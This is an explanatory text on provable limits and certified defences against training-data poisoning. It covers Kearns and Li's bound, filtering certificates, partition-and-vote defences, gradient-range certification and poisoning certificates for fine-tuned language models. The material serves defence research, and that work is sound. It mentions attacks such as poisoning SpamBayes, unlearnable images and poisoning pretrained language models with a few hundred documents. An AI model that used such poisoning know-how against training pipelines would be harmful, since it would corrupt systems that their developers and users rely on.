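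### When no learner can succeed

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that asks for good and bad examples one at a time. Each time, with probability β, an attacker who knows everything about the learner supplies whatever she likes instead. For almost any useful family of classifiers, they proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

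ε/(1 + ε)

A learner can therefore guarantee less than 10% error only if the attacker's share stays below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, no matter how much data or computing power the learner has.

The proof describes two worlds that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are four types of mango. In world 1, 10% of good mangoes are type A and the rest type B, while 10% of bad mangoes are type C and the rest type D. In world 2, types A and C swap places. When the learner asks for a good mango, the attacker sends type C in world 1 and type A in world 2. When it asks for a bad one, she does the reverse.

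| Type | World 1 | World 2 | Share of "good" examples, either world | Share of "bad" examples, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| B | Good | Good | 81.8% | 0% |
| C | Bad | Good | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| D | Bad | Bad | 0% | 81.8% |

With β = 1/11, genuine type A mangoes make up 10/11 × 10%, or 9.1%, of the "good" examples in world 1. The attacker's type C mangoes make up the same share, so nothing in the data shows which type is false. Whatever the classifier answers for type A is wrong in one of the worlds, and there it gets 10% of the good mangoes or 10% of the bad ones wrong. (A classifier that tossed a coin for types A and C would get only 5% of each wrong on average, so the limit applies to classifiers that always give the same answer.)

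The family of classifiers only has to contain two members that each call some inputs good that the other calls bad, and that both call some inputs good and some bad. Two straight lines that cross inside the mango square meet this condition.

Kearns and Li also showed that the limit isn't far from what a learner can achieve. If the family is finite and β is below ε/4, choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest examples gives an error below ε with high probability, although finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. For 10% error, that means tolerating up to 2.5% malicious examples. Getting closer to 9.1% takes much more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner that operates a distance Δ below the limit needs a number of examples on the order of

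ε/Δ² + d/Δ

where d measures how flexible the family is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient learners can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the fraction flipped isn't close to 50%.

The formula also gives β/(1 − β) as the lowest error that a learner could guarantee against a share β of poison. For 1% poison this is about 1%, yet Nelson and colleagues used that share to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most of that damage came from the way SpamBayes learns, so a better learner might have avoided it.

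### A bound on the loss after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm any attack could do to one particular dataset. Their defender removes every point outside a permitted region F, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Let r be the number of poisoned examples per clean one, ŵ the model the defender ends up with, and w any other model she could have chosen. Then, approximately,

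L_clean(ŵ) ≤ L_clean(w) + r · (highest loss of w on any point in F)

The argument has three steps:

1. The poisoned examples can't have negative loss, so the loss of ŵ on the clean data is at most its loss on the clean and poisoned data together.
2. Training chose ŵ because it has the lowest combined loss, so w can't have a lower one.
3. The poison that survives the filter lies in F, so it can add at most the last term to the loss of w.

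Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point that passes the filter. With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the final model's average clean loss is at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the final model misclassifies at most 8% of the clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues search for the model that gives the lowest bound, and the same search produces a strong attack whose damage can be compared with that bound.

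The bound assumes that the clean training loss is close to the test loss, which rules out ordinary overfitting, and that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter. It also assumes a convex loss, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Calculating the bound requires a clean copy of the data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage.

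They first tested a filter that removes points too far from the true average of their class. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, they certified that an SVM's error would stay below 7% on the digits 1 and 7 and below 10% on the dog and fish images. The worst attack they found raised the error to 4%. But on the IMDB film reviews, just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to add poison that the filter won't remove.

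The 7% figure is consistent with Kearns and Li's formula, which gives a minimum guaranteed error of 30% for that much poison, because their result concerns the worst possible problem and the digits 1 and 7 are easy to tell apart. The filter also used the true class averages, which no real defender has. When it estimated them from the poisoned data instead, an attack with the same amount of poison shifted the estimates and raised the error on the digits to 40%. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets.

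### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify neural networks without any assumption about the clean data. With 50 parts, it works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of the 50 parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts.
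2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the examples in sorted order, so that each model depends only on the contents of its part.
3. Give a new input to all 50 models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, return the class with the lower number.

Adding or removing an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 39 models vote "cat" and 11 vote "dog". Each change can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. After 13 changes, "cat" would still win by at least 26 to 24, so the prediction is safe against any 13 changes. A fourteenth could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and the result would then depend on how the classes are numbered.

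Thirteen examples are 0.026% of a training set of 50,000. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version may be removed from one part of the data and the new version added to another, so the certificate covers only six altered images. Even when the vote is unanimous, it covers at most 25 changes. These limits are small because the proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it.

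More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes after which at least half the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Data and number of parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
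| MNIST, 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is severe. A single ResNet-18 trained on all the images reaches about 95% accuracy, although Levine and Feizi used a different network. The individual models may underfit, or memorise their few training images and fail on new ones.

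The loss of accuracy almost disappears if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all 50,000 images without their labels and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half the test images were safe against 392 flipped labels, or 0.8% of the training labels.

A larger dataset also helps, because it can be split into more parts. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates how many parts a defender can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the amount of data one model needs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping parts instead of separate ones, which increased the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a certificate by up to 3.87 percentage points,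 with no loss of clean accuracy.

A certificate for single predictions also limits how far an availability attack can lower overall accuracy. With 50 parts, nine changes can't push accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images below about 50%, compared with 70.16% without an attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) explains that such figures are loose because they treat each test image separately. This allows the attacker a different set of poisoned examples for each image, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

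Voting guarantees almost nothing when the attacker alters nearly every example, as with unlearnable images. Each altered image counts as two changes, so altering all 50,000 makes 100,000 changes, while a vote among models trained on 50 separate parts of the data can withstand 25 at most. The defence would probably fail in practice too, because every part would contain the same kind of shortcut and the models would tend to make the same mistakes.

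The owners of unlearnable images would also like a guarantee that nobody can learn from the images. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) criticises existing methods for lacking one and proposes noise that provably raises the Bayes error, the error of the best possible classifier.

### Tracking every possible model

A certificate can allow changes to every example if it limits the size of each change. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, do this by following a range of possible values for each parameter through training. At every step they calculate the lowest and highest average gradient the attacker could cause, g_low and g_high, and widen the range accordingly:

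[w_low, w_high] ← [w_low − η g_high, w_high − η g_low]

The final ranges contain every model that any permitted attack could produce. The highest average loss within them is a certificate against availability attacks.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything, training must also clip each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 1, replacing 10 examples in a batch of 1,000 can shift the average gradient by at most 0.02, on top of any uncertainty from earlier steps. The same 10 replacements shift the average less in a larger batch, so larger batches give tighter certificates.

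On a task about household electricity use, the method gave a meaningful limit on a small network's error even when the attacker could slightly alter every example. Training with it usually takes less than twice as long. However, the ranges grow with each step, and they are wider for larger networks and for tasks with many classes. On MNIST with flipped labels, voting among 3,000 models gave stronger certificates in every test, but it took about 20 hours rather than a few seconds.

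Fowl and colleagues' attack reduces the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 to 6.25% by altering its CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8/255. A valid certificate for the same setting therefore can't guarantee accuracy above 6.25%, however much the certification method improves.

Sosnin and colleagues also certified fine-tuning. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out one rare disease, then retrained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the new ones. If the attacker could alter pixels instead, the guaranteed benefit disappeared with small changes to about 500 scans.

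Parameter ranges overstate the danger because they combine worst cases that no single attack could cause together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly finds the worst possible attack, and the damage it does is the tightest limit that can be proved.

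So far this works only for linear models with 80 to 320 training points. In one test with 100 points, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With more flips it still gave valid limits, while earlier methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy. In another test, the attacker tried to keep the training loss as high as possible, which is close to the definition of induced underfitting. Changing 50 of the 320 target values in a diabetes dataset made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

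Both methods assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order. Their certificates therefore don't apply if an attacker can tamper with either.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Voting reduces accuracy less when the models don't have to learn everything from their own part of the data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the same one-billion-parameter language model on each. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. Their main comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show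 how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

Guarantees for free text are much weaker, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts and used the parts to fine-tune three other language models. With ordinary voting, they could certify only about the first six tokens of an answer on average against one change to the data, and less than one token against nine.

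These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data and assume that nobody has poisoned the pretrained model. Extending them to web text would mean pretraining about 500 separate models, each on 0.2% of the text, to protect even a unanimous prediction against 250 added documents, the number used in Souly and colleagues' attack.
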